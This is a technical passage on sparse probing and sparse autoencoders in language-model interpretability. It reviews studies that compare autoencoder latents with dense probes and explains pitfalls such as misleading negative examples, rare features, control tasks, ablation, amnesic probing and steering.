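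With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a probe on latents was selected from the larger toolkit for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The toolkit method does not explain this result, because latents also did worse on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best probe on latents directly with the best baseline. Latents also had no significant advantage in a repeat on Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of autoencoders, though they did clearly better on a few tasks.

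The experimenters used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have favoured the baselines. They also chose autoencoders and values of k by their test scores, which slightly favoured the latents. The number of latents in the dictionary hardly mattered, but the best autoencoders for probing were the least sparse, those with the most latents active on each input. This is awkward for the method, because sparsity is supposed to make latents interpretable.

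### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What the experimenters changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | the two toolkits |
| Class imbalance | positives made up 5 to 95 per cent of the examples | the two toolkits |
| Label noise | flipped up to half of the training labels | one probe on 128 latents against logistic regression |
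| Shifted data | altered the language, names or style of the test examples in eight tasks | one probe on latents against logistic regression |

The last two comparisons use a single probe on each side because the validation data no longer resemble the test data and so cannot guide the choice of method.

Latents brought no meaningful improvement at any number of examples, class balance or noise level. With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, and the experimenters broke these ties in favour of the latents. With the larger toolkit, they therefore usually chose a probe on latents when examples were scarce, which is where latents were supposed to help, but the average score still did not rise.

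One likely reason is that choosing the latents also takes labels. If 16,384 irrelevant latents each fired at random on half of all inputs, about 16 of them would match ten labels perfectly by chance. Real latents fire far less often and are not independent, so the number would differ, but a handful of examples is still too few to reliably identify the right latent among so many. A dense probe avoids this choice, and its L2 penalty limits overfitting from estimating many weights.

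On the shifted data, probes on latents lost more performance on average than logistic regression did. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. As an earlier example showed, a latent can avoid a misleading correlation in the training labels, but this doesn't help if the latent is narrower than the concept.

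The experimenters also tested whether irrelevant latents had caused the failure. For three of the tasks, one language model described each of the top eight latents, and another model ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the latent ranked most relevant raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. These gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift. The ranking was also unreliable. For "living room", the latent ranked last, supposedly one for laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.65.

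### A baseline that threw information away

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2024) found that probes on latents slightly outperformed probes on activations. It used only one dataset, so the difference may be due to chance, and Kantamneni and colleagues also questioned its baseline. Bricken and colleagues summarised each text by the largest value of each latent across all tokens, and for the baseline they used the largest value of each coordinate of the activation vector.

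Taking the maximum over a text's tokens makes sense for a latent but not for a coordinate that has no meaning of its own. Suppose the strength of a concept is a₁ + a₂. One text has two tokens with activations (2, 2) and (0, 0), so the concept's strength reaches 4. Another has tokens with activations (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so the strength is 0 at both. Each coordinate has a maximum of 2 in both texts, so a probe on these maxima cannot distinguish them. A latent that computes a₁ + a₂ has a maximum of 4 in the first text and 0 in the second.

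Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token. For activation vectors x₁, x₂, … it computes

score = Σ_t α_t (v · x_t), where α_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s).

Training sets both vectors. The vector q determines which tokens count, and v reads the concept from them.

On a random sample of 60 tasks, latents pooled over all tokens beat the last-token baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for latents taken only from the last token. When the baselines could also use every token, the pooled latents' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. More than half of their apparent advantage therefore came from limiting the baselines to the last token. The remaining 8.7 per cent may include tasks where latents do help, but a researcher would need a way to recognise those tasks in advance.

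### Features known in advance

Nobody knows whether Gemma has a single feature for front-page headlines, so a low score on that task could reflect the model's representation rather than the autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, removed this uncertainty by generating the activation vectors themselves:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b.

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is inactive. There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. Some features are far more common than others. Many also form hierarchies, in which a narrow feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when a broader one such as "dog" is. Every feature is a straight direction by construction, which is what autoencoders are designed for.

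Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million of these vectors. They matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and computed the latent's F1 for predicting when that feature was active. The best kind averaged an F1 of about 0.88. Dense logistic probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, with an AUROC of 0.9999.

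The two F1 scores are not quite comparable. The experimenters chose a cut-off for each probe that maximised its F1 on validation data, but they counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 50,000 inputs, close to the average rate in this benchmark. A latent that fires strongly on all 100 and faintly on 50 others has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. A higher cut-off would raise its F1 to 1 without any change to the autoencoder. Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may therefore come from the difference in cut-offs.

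The averaging favours the autoencoders because each latent counts only for the feature it matches best, and features that no latent matches do not lower the score. With 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 of the features must go unmatched. An F1 of 0.88 therefore measures how well the latents track the features they match, but not what share of all the features is matched.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the dictionary too small because they expect a real language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. A small dictionary makes latents more likely to mix features, since a mixed latent can reduce the reconstruction error on more inputs. They conclude that the autoencoders and their training are at fault, not the assumption that features are linear. That is right for these data, where the assumption holds exactly, but non-linear features could add to the problem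 in a real model.

The benchmark results also show that choosing an autoencoder by reconstruction error, which requires no labels, can lead a researcher to pick one with a worse F1. A matching pursuit autoencoder picks its latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is left of the activation vector. It had the lowest reconstruction error but a poor F1. When the experimenters squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, which increases the interference between them, its reconstructions improved and its F1 fell. The Matryoshka autoencoder had the best F1 but reconstructed the vectors poorly. In training, its first 128 latents must reconstruct each vector on their own, then its first 512, and so on, which pushes general features into the early latents.

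Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision, and none of the autoencoders came close to a perfect F1 at any setting.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the same contrast between Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders trained on real language models that includes sparse probing. They also warn that SAEBench scores vary a lot between runs, so small differences between two designs mean little unless researchers train several copies of each, which is often too expensive.

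### Newer autoencoders on the same tasks

Later autoencoder designs should have reduced the shortfall if it came from the crudeness of early ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. With 16 latents, the newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Later researchers have used the same 113 tasks to test new training methods. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the fact that reconstruction error does not measure how well a probe can read a concept. For a matrix X with one activation vector per row, a least-squares probe with an L2 penalty turns a list of n target values y into the predictions

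ŷ = K_X y, where K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The reconstructions X̂ give a different matrix, K_X̂. Deshpande's autoencoder minimises the usual reconstruction error plus a penalty on the difference between K_X y and K_X̂ y. The targets y are random, so the autoencoder needs no concept labels.

An autoencoder that can only keep or drop whole directions shows the effect most clearly. If σ² is the sum of squared activations along a direction, dropping it adds σ² to the reconstruction error but [σ²/(σ² + nλ)]² to the new penalty. With nλ = 1, dropping a direction with σ² = 9 adds 9 to the reconstruction error and 0.81 to the penalty, while dropping one with σ² = 1 adds 1 and 0.25. The weaker direction counts a ninth as much as the stronger one for reconstruction, but nearly a third as much for the probes' predictions. Training an autoencoder on reconstruction alone therefore puts less weight on keeping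 a concept with a small effect on the activations, even if a probe could read it easily.

On GPT-2 small, the new penalty reduced the error in the probes' predictions by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent in three pairs of runs, with no loss in reconstruction. Deshpande then trained one pair of autoencoders on Pythia-160M, with and without the penalty, and compared them on the 113 tasks, using probes that picked one, two or five latents by L1 selection. With five latents, the autoencoder trained with the penalty had an AUROC 0.004 lower than the other (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.007 lower). Because many of the tasks resemble each other, Deshpande grouped them into 60 families before averaging, and the autoencoder trained with the penalty did better in 29 of these.

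The difference is tiny and comes from a single pair of autoencoders, so it is weak evidence that the penalty does harm. But the experiment does distinguish keeping concepts readable from gathering them into a few latents. Probes on all the latents together scored almost the same for both autoencoders, and an objective designed to keep concepts readable did not gather them into fewer latents. The four-concept study also found that autoencoders kept the concepts but spread them over many latents.

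Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, addressed a different problem, the tendency of autoencoders to learn different latents from different random seeds. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a small optimisation problem for every activation vector:

minimise ½‖x − W_dec f − b_dec‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), with every fᵢ ≥ 0.

The method then keeps the latents above zero and refits their values without the penalty, as a sparse probe does with its weights. The penalty shrinks these values, which would distort the directions the method learns from them. In a version for Pythia-160M without the refit, 9,767 of the 12,288 latents never fired, compared with none when the refit was included.

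Across four models, ConSDL's latents were much more consistent between seeds than those of six standard designs. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.84, against 0.71 for the other designs, and the average correlation between matched activations was 0.78, against 0.57. But ConSDL scored about the same as the other designs on the 113 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest dictionaries.

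| | Pythia-160M, k = 1 | Pythia-160M, k = 5 | GPT-2 small, k = 1 | GPT-2 small, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Top-K | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Matching pursuit comes last, as it did on the synthetic data, but Matryoshka autoencoders no longer come first. The table includes no supervised probe on raw activations, so it does not show how far any of the dictionaries falls short of one.

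The scores at k = 1 may also be too low for some tasks. Choi and colleagues picked the latent whose activation differed most between the classes, in either direction, and used that activation directly as the score for the concept. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, the best latent for recognising male historical figures fired on references to women. Its AUROC was 0.892, but would have been 0.108 without a classifier to reverse its sign.

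Most of the designs in the table score within 0.03 of each other at k = 1. Korznikov and colleagues' largely random autoencoders also came within 0.03 of fully trained ones. The tasks and models differ, but if fully training an autoencoder adds so little to its sparse-probing score, that score is not a sensitive way to rank designs.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Defenders of autoencoders reply, as *Position* does, that tasks with concepts specified in advance test autoencoders on the wrong use. An autoencoder at least offers a list of candidates for concepts that nobody has thought to label.

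Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Kantamneni and colleagues themselves. In one of their tasks, telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a single latent reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to check how the texts ended, and they found a flaw in the dataset that nobody had been looking for. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

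Another latent, one of a million, seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Its activations often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where they differed did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from the dataset's on 25 per cent of them. In an earlier check by the dataset's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13 per cent of the labels, so some of the differences may be the language models' errors.

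On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent was right more often than a probe on 128 latents, which was right more often than logistic regression on the raw activations. But all three had about the same accuracy on the full set of sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. A classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence only when its prediction differs from the label, so one that follows the labels less closely has an advantage on these sentences, whether or not it captures grammar better.

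In both cases, the researchers later found the same problem without an autoencoder. They ran the logistic probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The sentences that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical, despite being labelled grammatical, were also mostly mislabelled. The examples also don't show that autoencoders can find such problems without labels, because the researchers used labels to pick out the two latents. They do support the smaller claim that autoencoders are convenient. Public websites already describe many latents, and a set of latents can show several separate reasons for a classification, whereas a dense probe combines them into one score.

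Kantamneni and colleagues cite a few cases closer to real discovery. Marks and colleagues (2024) used latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann (2024) found undesirable features in a model trained to predict human preferences. Each study examines one example closely, so together they show that latents can reveal something useful but not how often this happens. The studies also differ in how carefully they compare latents with simpler methods.

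Discovering a concept also depends on describing its latent correctly. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone who searched the descriptions for Italy would not have found it. A latent can also predict a concept without representing it. The best latent for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, with an AUROC of 0.78, fired on strings of numbers, which suggests that its score reflects a coincidental pattern in the dataset.

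The 113 tasks provide little evidence about discovery, since every probe in them had labels. The results on generated data are more direct evidence, because the autoencoders there learned without labels and the experimenters used the known features only to score them. An F1 of 0.88 is respectable for a method that has to find the features by itself. The features that no latent matched are a more serious problem for discovery, since a researcher working on a real model would have no way of knowing they were missing.

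Consistency between seeds also matters, because if two runs on the same data produce different latents, it is hard to say which of them belong to the model. Choi and colleagues tested consistency and feature recovery on synthetic data with known features. In the simplest setting, where all features were equally common, a Top-K autoencoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones when there were 3,072 features, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Across methods, consistency between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations.

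These results suggest that unsupervised methods can avoid poor discovery. However, the features in these data were active independently, while those in SynthSAEBench were correlated and hierarchical. ConSDL was also much less consistent on real models than on synthetic data.

ConSDL also shows how a labelled benchmark can miss an improvement in discovery. On CLIP, a model that relates images to text, it learned about 9,000 latents that reappeared across seeds, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU autoencoder of the same size. The ReLU autoencoder had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five that responded to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. Each of the five could well score worse than the single broad latent on the label "beer bottle", because it would miss bottles without the specific feature it responds to. A researcher studying how CLIP represents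 such pictures might still prefer the five.

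## Misleading labels and neurons the model may not use

A broad label such as "beer bottle" can lower a narrow latent's score, but labels can also make a score misleadingly high. A sparse probe picks the neurons that best separate the positive examples from the negative ones, and those neurons may track something other than the intended concept.

### Choosing the negative examples

Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that responds to politicians, with politicians' names as the positive examples. If the negative examples are all names of other people, a neuron that fires on anything political, including "The Democratic Party", separates the classes perfectly. If the negative examples are random tokens, hardly any of them belong to a person's name, so a neuron that fires on people in general separates the classes almost perfectly.

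Suppose a network has one neuron for politicians, one for politics and one for people, and each fires on every example of its own concept and on nothing else. With as many negative examples as positive ones, their F1 scores for the label "politician" are:

| Negative examples | Politician neuron | Politics neuron | Person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's names | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Random tokens | 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
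| Half other people's names, half political text without names | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the mixed negatives identify the right neuron. Even they would not rule out a neuron for famous people if the other people in them were all obscure, because negative examples exclude only the alternatives that someone thought to include.

Gurnee and colleagues built several such precautions into their datasets. For numerators in mathematical formulas, half the negative examples were denominators and half were random tokens. For verb tense, all the negatives were verbs, so a probe could not score well just by recognising verbs. For facts about people, they used only the activations on the surname, since a first name often reveals a person's gender. They also skipped the first 50 tokens of each source file, which often contain a licence rather than code. However, all the text for the language-recognition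 tasks came from parliamentary speeches, and they acknowledge that the probes may have picked up a style or topic instead of the language.

### Rare features

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that predicted with an F1 above 0.95 whether a token in an arXiv paper belonged to the title. But when they counted all the tokens that activated the neuron, fewer than half were in titles, and the rest were in section headings.

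For example, suppose a collection of papers has a million tokens, with 2,000 in titles and 3,000 in section headings, and a neuron fires on all of these and nothing else. The probing dataset contains the 2,000 title tokens and 6,000 others chosen at random. Headings make up 0.3 per cent of the tokens outside titles, so only about 18 of the 6,000 negatives come from headings. In this dataset the neuron detects titles with a precision of 2,000/2,018 and an F1 above 0.99. In the whole collection its precision is 2,000/5,000, or 0.40, and its F1 is 0.57.

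The general relationship is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the recall, f is the share of negatives on which the neuron fires and π is the share of positives. Here r is 1 and f is 0.003. Lowering π from 0.25 in the dataset to 0.002 in the collection is enough to reduce precision from 0.99 to 0.40. An experimenter who knows how common the concept is in ordinary text can use the formula to correct the score.

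The correction requires a reliable estimate of f, which is hard to get when the unwanted feature is very rare. If the concept and an unrelated feature each occur on one token in 100,000, then 6,000 random negatives have only a 6 per cent chance of including the unrelated feature. A neuron that fires on both will usually get a perfect F1, although half of its activations have nothing to do with the concept. Plots can also hide the problem. The headings are clearly visible in raw counts, but if the experimenter scales the histograms for positives and negatives to the same total area, they make up a barely visible 0.3 per cent of the negatives' histogram.

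Recording a neuron on a much wider range of text, as with the compound words, can reveal a second feature but can't rule one out. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that appeared to fire only on French, but it also fired on French names and other words associated with France when they appeared in other languages. They suggest looking for rarer exceptions by checking the neuron's strongest activations in text collections likely to contain little French.

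### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Precision and recall can show whether a label is too narrow or too broad for a neuron. Suppose the label is "French" and the text is divided equally among the nine languages in the parliamentary data, four of which are Romance languages. The label is too narrow for a neuron that fires on every token in a Romance language, which has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. It is too broad for a neuron that fires only on French nouns. If those nouns make up a quarter of the French tokens, this neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. Both neurons have an F1 of 0.40.

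The experimenter can then change the label and test again. In the example, the neuron that responded to titles had a corrected precision of 0.40, which suggests that it needs a broader label. "Title or section heading" would fit the neuron perfectly.

A neuron can also have low precision because it is polysemantic and so fires on many negatives. Gurnee and colleagues report that every neuron they found for a compound word had higher recall than precision. Looking at the false positives usually reveals which explanation is right. Section headings are obviously related to titles, but the other phrases that activated the "prime factors" neuron have little in common.

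Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually reduces precision, as does giving the positive class more weight in training. Gurnee and colleagues weight the classes equally, which favours recall when positives are scarce. Before concluding that a neuron is broader than its label, it is therefore worth checking whether a higher cut-off removes the false positives.

### Finding the redundant neurons

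A sparse probe's list of neurons may be incomplete because the L1 penalty tends to leave out near-duplicates. Suppose three neurons detect French with F1 scores of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 and make mostly the same mistakes. A 3-sparse probe may select the first neuron, plus two much weaker ones that correct some of its mistakes, and omit the other two French neurons.

Iterative pruning finds them by removing the selected neurons and repeating the procedure. With k = 1, the held-out scores in this example would be 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, followed by a sharp drop. The experimenter should stop when the score is close to that of randomly chosen neurons. The score may never fall much below that level, since even random neurons can carry some information about a concept.

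Gurnee and colleagues point out that neurons may be redundant only within the probing dataset. If the negative examples are names of people who aren't politicians, the politician neuron and the politics neuron fire on the same examples, so the probe could select either. Pruning finds both, and running them on ordinary text then shows which one fires on "The Democratic Party". But pruning uses the same labels in every round. If the labels are misleading, or the probe selects a decoy neuron first, later rounds may find more neurons with the same fault.

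### Control tasks

Even with good labels, a probe may predict a concept because it has learned the task from its training examples, using activations that merely identify each word. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, whatever the sentence. As in Antverg and Belinkov's control task, a probe can do well only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define

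selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives percentages for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, compressed to ten numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
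| Neural network with far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network can memorise almost any labelling of the words. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

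Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first, and 96.3 per cent accurate on an untrained version of the network. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied much less on word identity in the second layer, so equal accuracy there is better evidence of grammatical information.

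Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property, but low selectivity is less reliable evidence that they don't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels from the language model through a prompt. Its accuracy on a control task of this kind was 74.5 per cent, about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. The paper argues that random labels do not guarantee that all the control accuracy comes from the probe. Activations usually contain the identity of the word, and the random label depends only on that, so low selectivity may mean only that words are easy to identify.

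A control task should also test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run leads to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. As one control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among the vectors at each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

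### Does a small k prevent memorisation?

A standard counting argument shows that a k-sparse probe can memorise few labels. If each word has one activation vector and a random yes-or-no label, a linear probe on k neurons has a 50% chance of fitting every label when there are 2(k + 1) words. That is 12 words for k = 5 and 1,538 for a dense probe on 768 coordinates.

Choosing the neurons gives the probe extra freedom, but not enough to change the conclusion. With 100 words, a probe on five fixed neurons can produce at most 151 million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five neurons from 10,000. Even if every choice produced different labellings, the probe could perfectly fit fewer than one in 10,000 random labellings.

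A small k largely prevents a probe from memorising a vocabulary, but it does not rule out a shortcut that needs only one or two neurons. If "was" appears in most of the past-tense sentences and in none of the others, a neuron that detects "was" gives a high score at k = 1. A control task with the same k can also help detect such shortcuts, because a neuron for one very common word will predict that word's random label too.

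A single neuron can predict a concept almost perfectly even if nothing in the later layers depends on that neuron. This casts doubt on Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that a small probe is also a more reliable sign that the network uses the concept later on.

### Removing a neuron

The usual way to test whether a network depends on a neuron is ablation, which means fixing the neuron's activation, often at zero, and measuring what changes. Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that seemed specific to French, the programming language Go and US patents, and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but by only 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

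If both models started with a loss of 3, the first increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth, and the second by less than 1 per cent. The smaller model clearly depends on its French neuron. Loss on other kinds of text hardly changed, but this is limited evidence that the neuron has a specialised role. The neuron is already close to zero on most text that isn't French, so setting it to zero there changes very little.

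The result for the larger model is harder to interpret because that model has far more neurons than the smaller one, and several of them may do the same job. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to a sum on French text, and a later neuron responds whenever the sum exceeds 3. Removing any one of the three leaves a sum of 4, so the later neuron still responds, but removing two stops the response. Testing the three neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

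Gurnee and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive. Removing these neurons individually had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about those facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either earlier layers had already computed the fact and the neurons merely responded to it, or other neurons could compensate. Removing the neurons as a group would help distinguish these explanations. Sajjad and colleagues note that trying every group is computationally infeasible, but iterative pruning gives a natural starting group.

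Removing almost any large group of neurons can damage a network, so an ablation needs a comparison with equally many random neurons. Lo and colleagues removed the half of DistilBERT's neurons that responded most to place names, and its F1 for recognising names fell from 0.937 to 0.034. In DistilGPT2, however, removing a random half did more damage than removing the selected half. A network's dependence on particular neurons can also be temporary: after two more passes through the training data, DistilBERT's F1 had recovered to 0.915.

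### Amnesic probing

Ablating a neuron tests that neuron. Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing*, tests the concept itself by removing everything that a linear probe could use to predict it. The experimenter trains a linear probe and removes its direction from every activation vector,

h′ = h − (h · w)w,

where w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one. A new probe can often still predict the concept from h′, so the experimenter removes its direction as well and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The altered activations then go back into the model. Iterative pruning follows the same pattern but removes individual neurons instead of arbitrary directions.

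Elazar and colleagues applied this to the final layer of BERT, which predicts a word at each position. Before any change, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly. All figures in the table are percentages, except the number of directions removed from the 768-dimensional vectors.

| Concept | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
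|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The start of a phrase was easy to predict from the activations, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information harmed them far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions do seem to depend on it. The test is not very informative about dependencies, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the predictions.

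Across six concepts, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the concept. Six is too few to estimate a correlation well, but the result for phrases shows that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the concept. That result is limited because BERT could see the word it was predicting, so it mostly had to copy. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in layers before the last one.

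*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why removing a single direction is not enough. Suppose the activation vector contains the same label twice, h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the label from the second coordinate. If the model uses the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the label is still present. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change even though it needs the label.

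Jiang removed one direction from small models trained on tasks such as parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). In every case tested, a new probe regained the original accuracy. But in a fine-tuned Pythia-160M, removing many directions eliminated 71 per cent of the accuracy above chance on parity, compared with 2.4 per cent for random directions. Most of the pretrained models still had some linear trace of the label, so removing it completely might have reduced accuracy further. The results also varied considerably between training runs.

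Removing every linear trace of information doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. In one run, a small model still solved the parity task after removing 23 directions had reduced new linear probes to chance. The model may have used a nonlinear trace that those probes could not detect.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

A neuron that detects a concept in the input may be useless for producing it in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately for sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they strongly increased the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", took the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens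 and computed

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability,

minus the same quantity without the intervention.

Latents rarely scored high on both measures. In the first half of the network, they tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while the last third showed the opposite pattern. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Increasing it moderately did little, and increasing it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and increasing it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

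The input score is a strict measure of detection. A latent that fires on "Paris" and promotes "France" would get an input score of zero, although it detects "Paris". The study therefore shows only that latents seldom detect and promote the same tokens, not that latents for abstract concepts such as tense never do both.

Selecting latents by output score improved steering. With a high threshold, the average number of promoted tokens in each generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, since the output score measures an increase in the same tokens. Better evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark that also rates fluency and instruction-following. Arad and colleagues raised the average AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with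 lower scores from an earlier study. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose latents had low output scores. Prompting the model still worked much better, scoring about 1.07.

A probe trained on labels for the input has the same limitation as the input score, since it selects units that detect the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training sparse probes to predict a property of the next token rather than of the current input. This should favour neurons in the right part of the network, but the experimenter would still have to change their activations to confirm an effect. That test should include unrelated concepts, because steering in the four-concept study was only weakly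 selective.

### Matching the experiment to the claim

Ablation and steering can lead to different conclusions about the same activations. In one layer of a fine-tuned Mamba, a type of recurrent language model, Jiang found that copying the activation vector from one input to another almost completely transferred the model's answer on parity. Removing any single tested direction from that layer had almost no effect, so none of those directions was necessary on its own.

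A good score from a sparse probe on held-out data supports the claim that a few neurons predict the label on similar data. Stronger claims need further experiments:

| Claim | Extra experiment |
|---|---|
| The neuron responds only to this concept | Run it on a large, varied body of text and count what activates it |
| The list of neurons is complete | Prune and repeat until the score is close to that of random neurons |
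| The probe reads the concept and not a shortcut | Train a probe with the same k on a control task built around the shortcut |
| The model needs the neuron | Ablate it, alone and with its redundant partners, and compare with random neurons |
| The model needs the concept at this layer | Remove all the directions that predict it, check with a new probe, and compare with random directions |
| The neuron controls the concept in the output | Change its activation and measure the effect on this concept and on unrelated ones |
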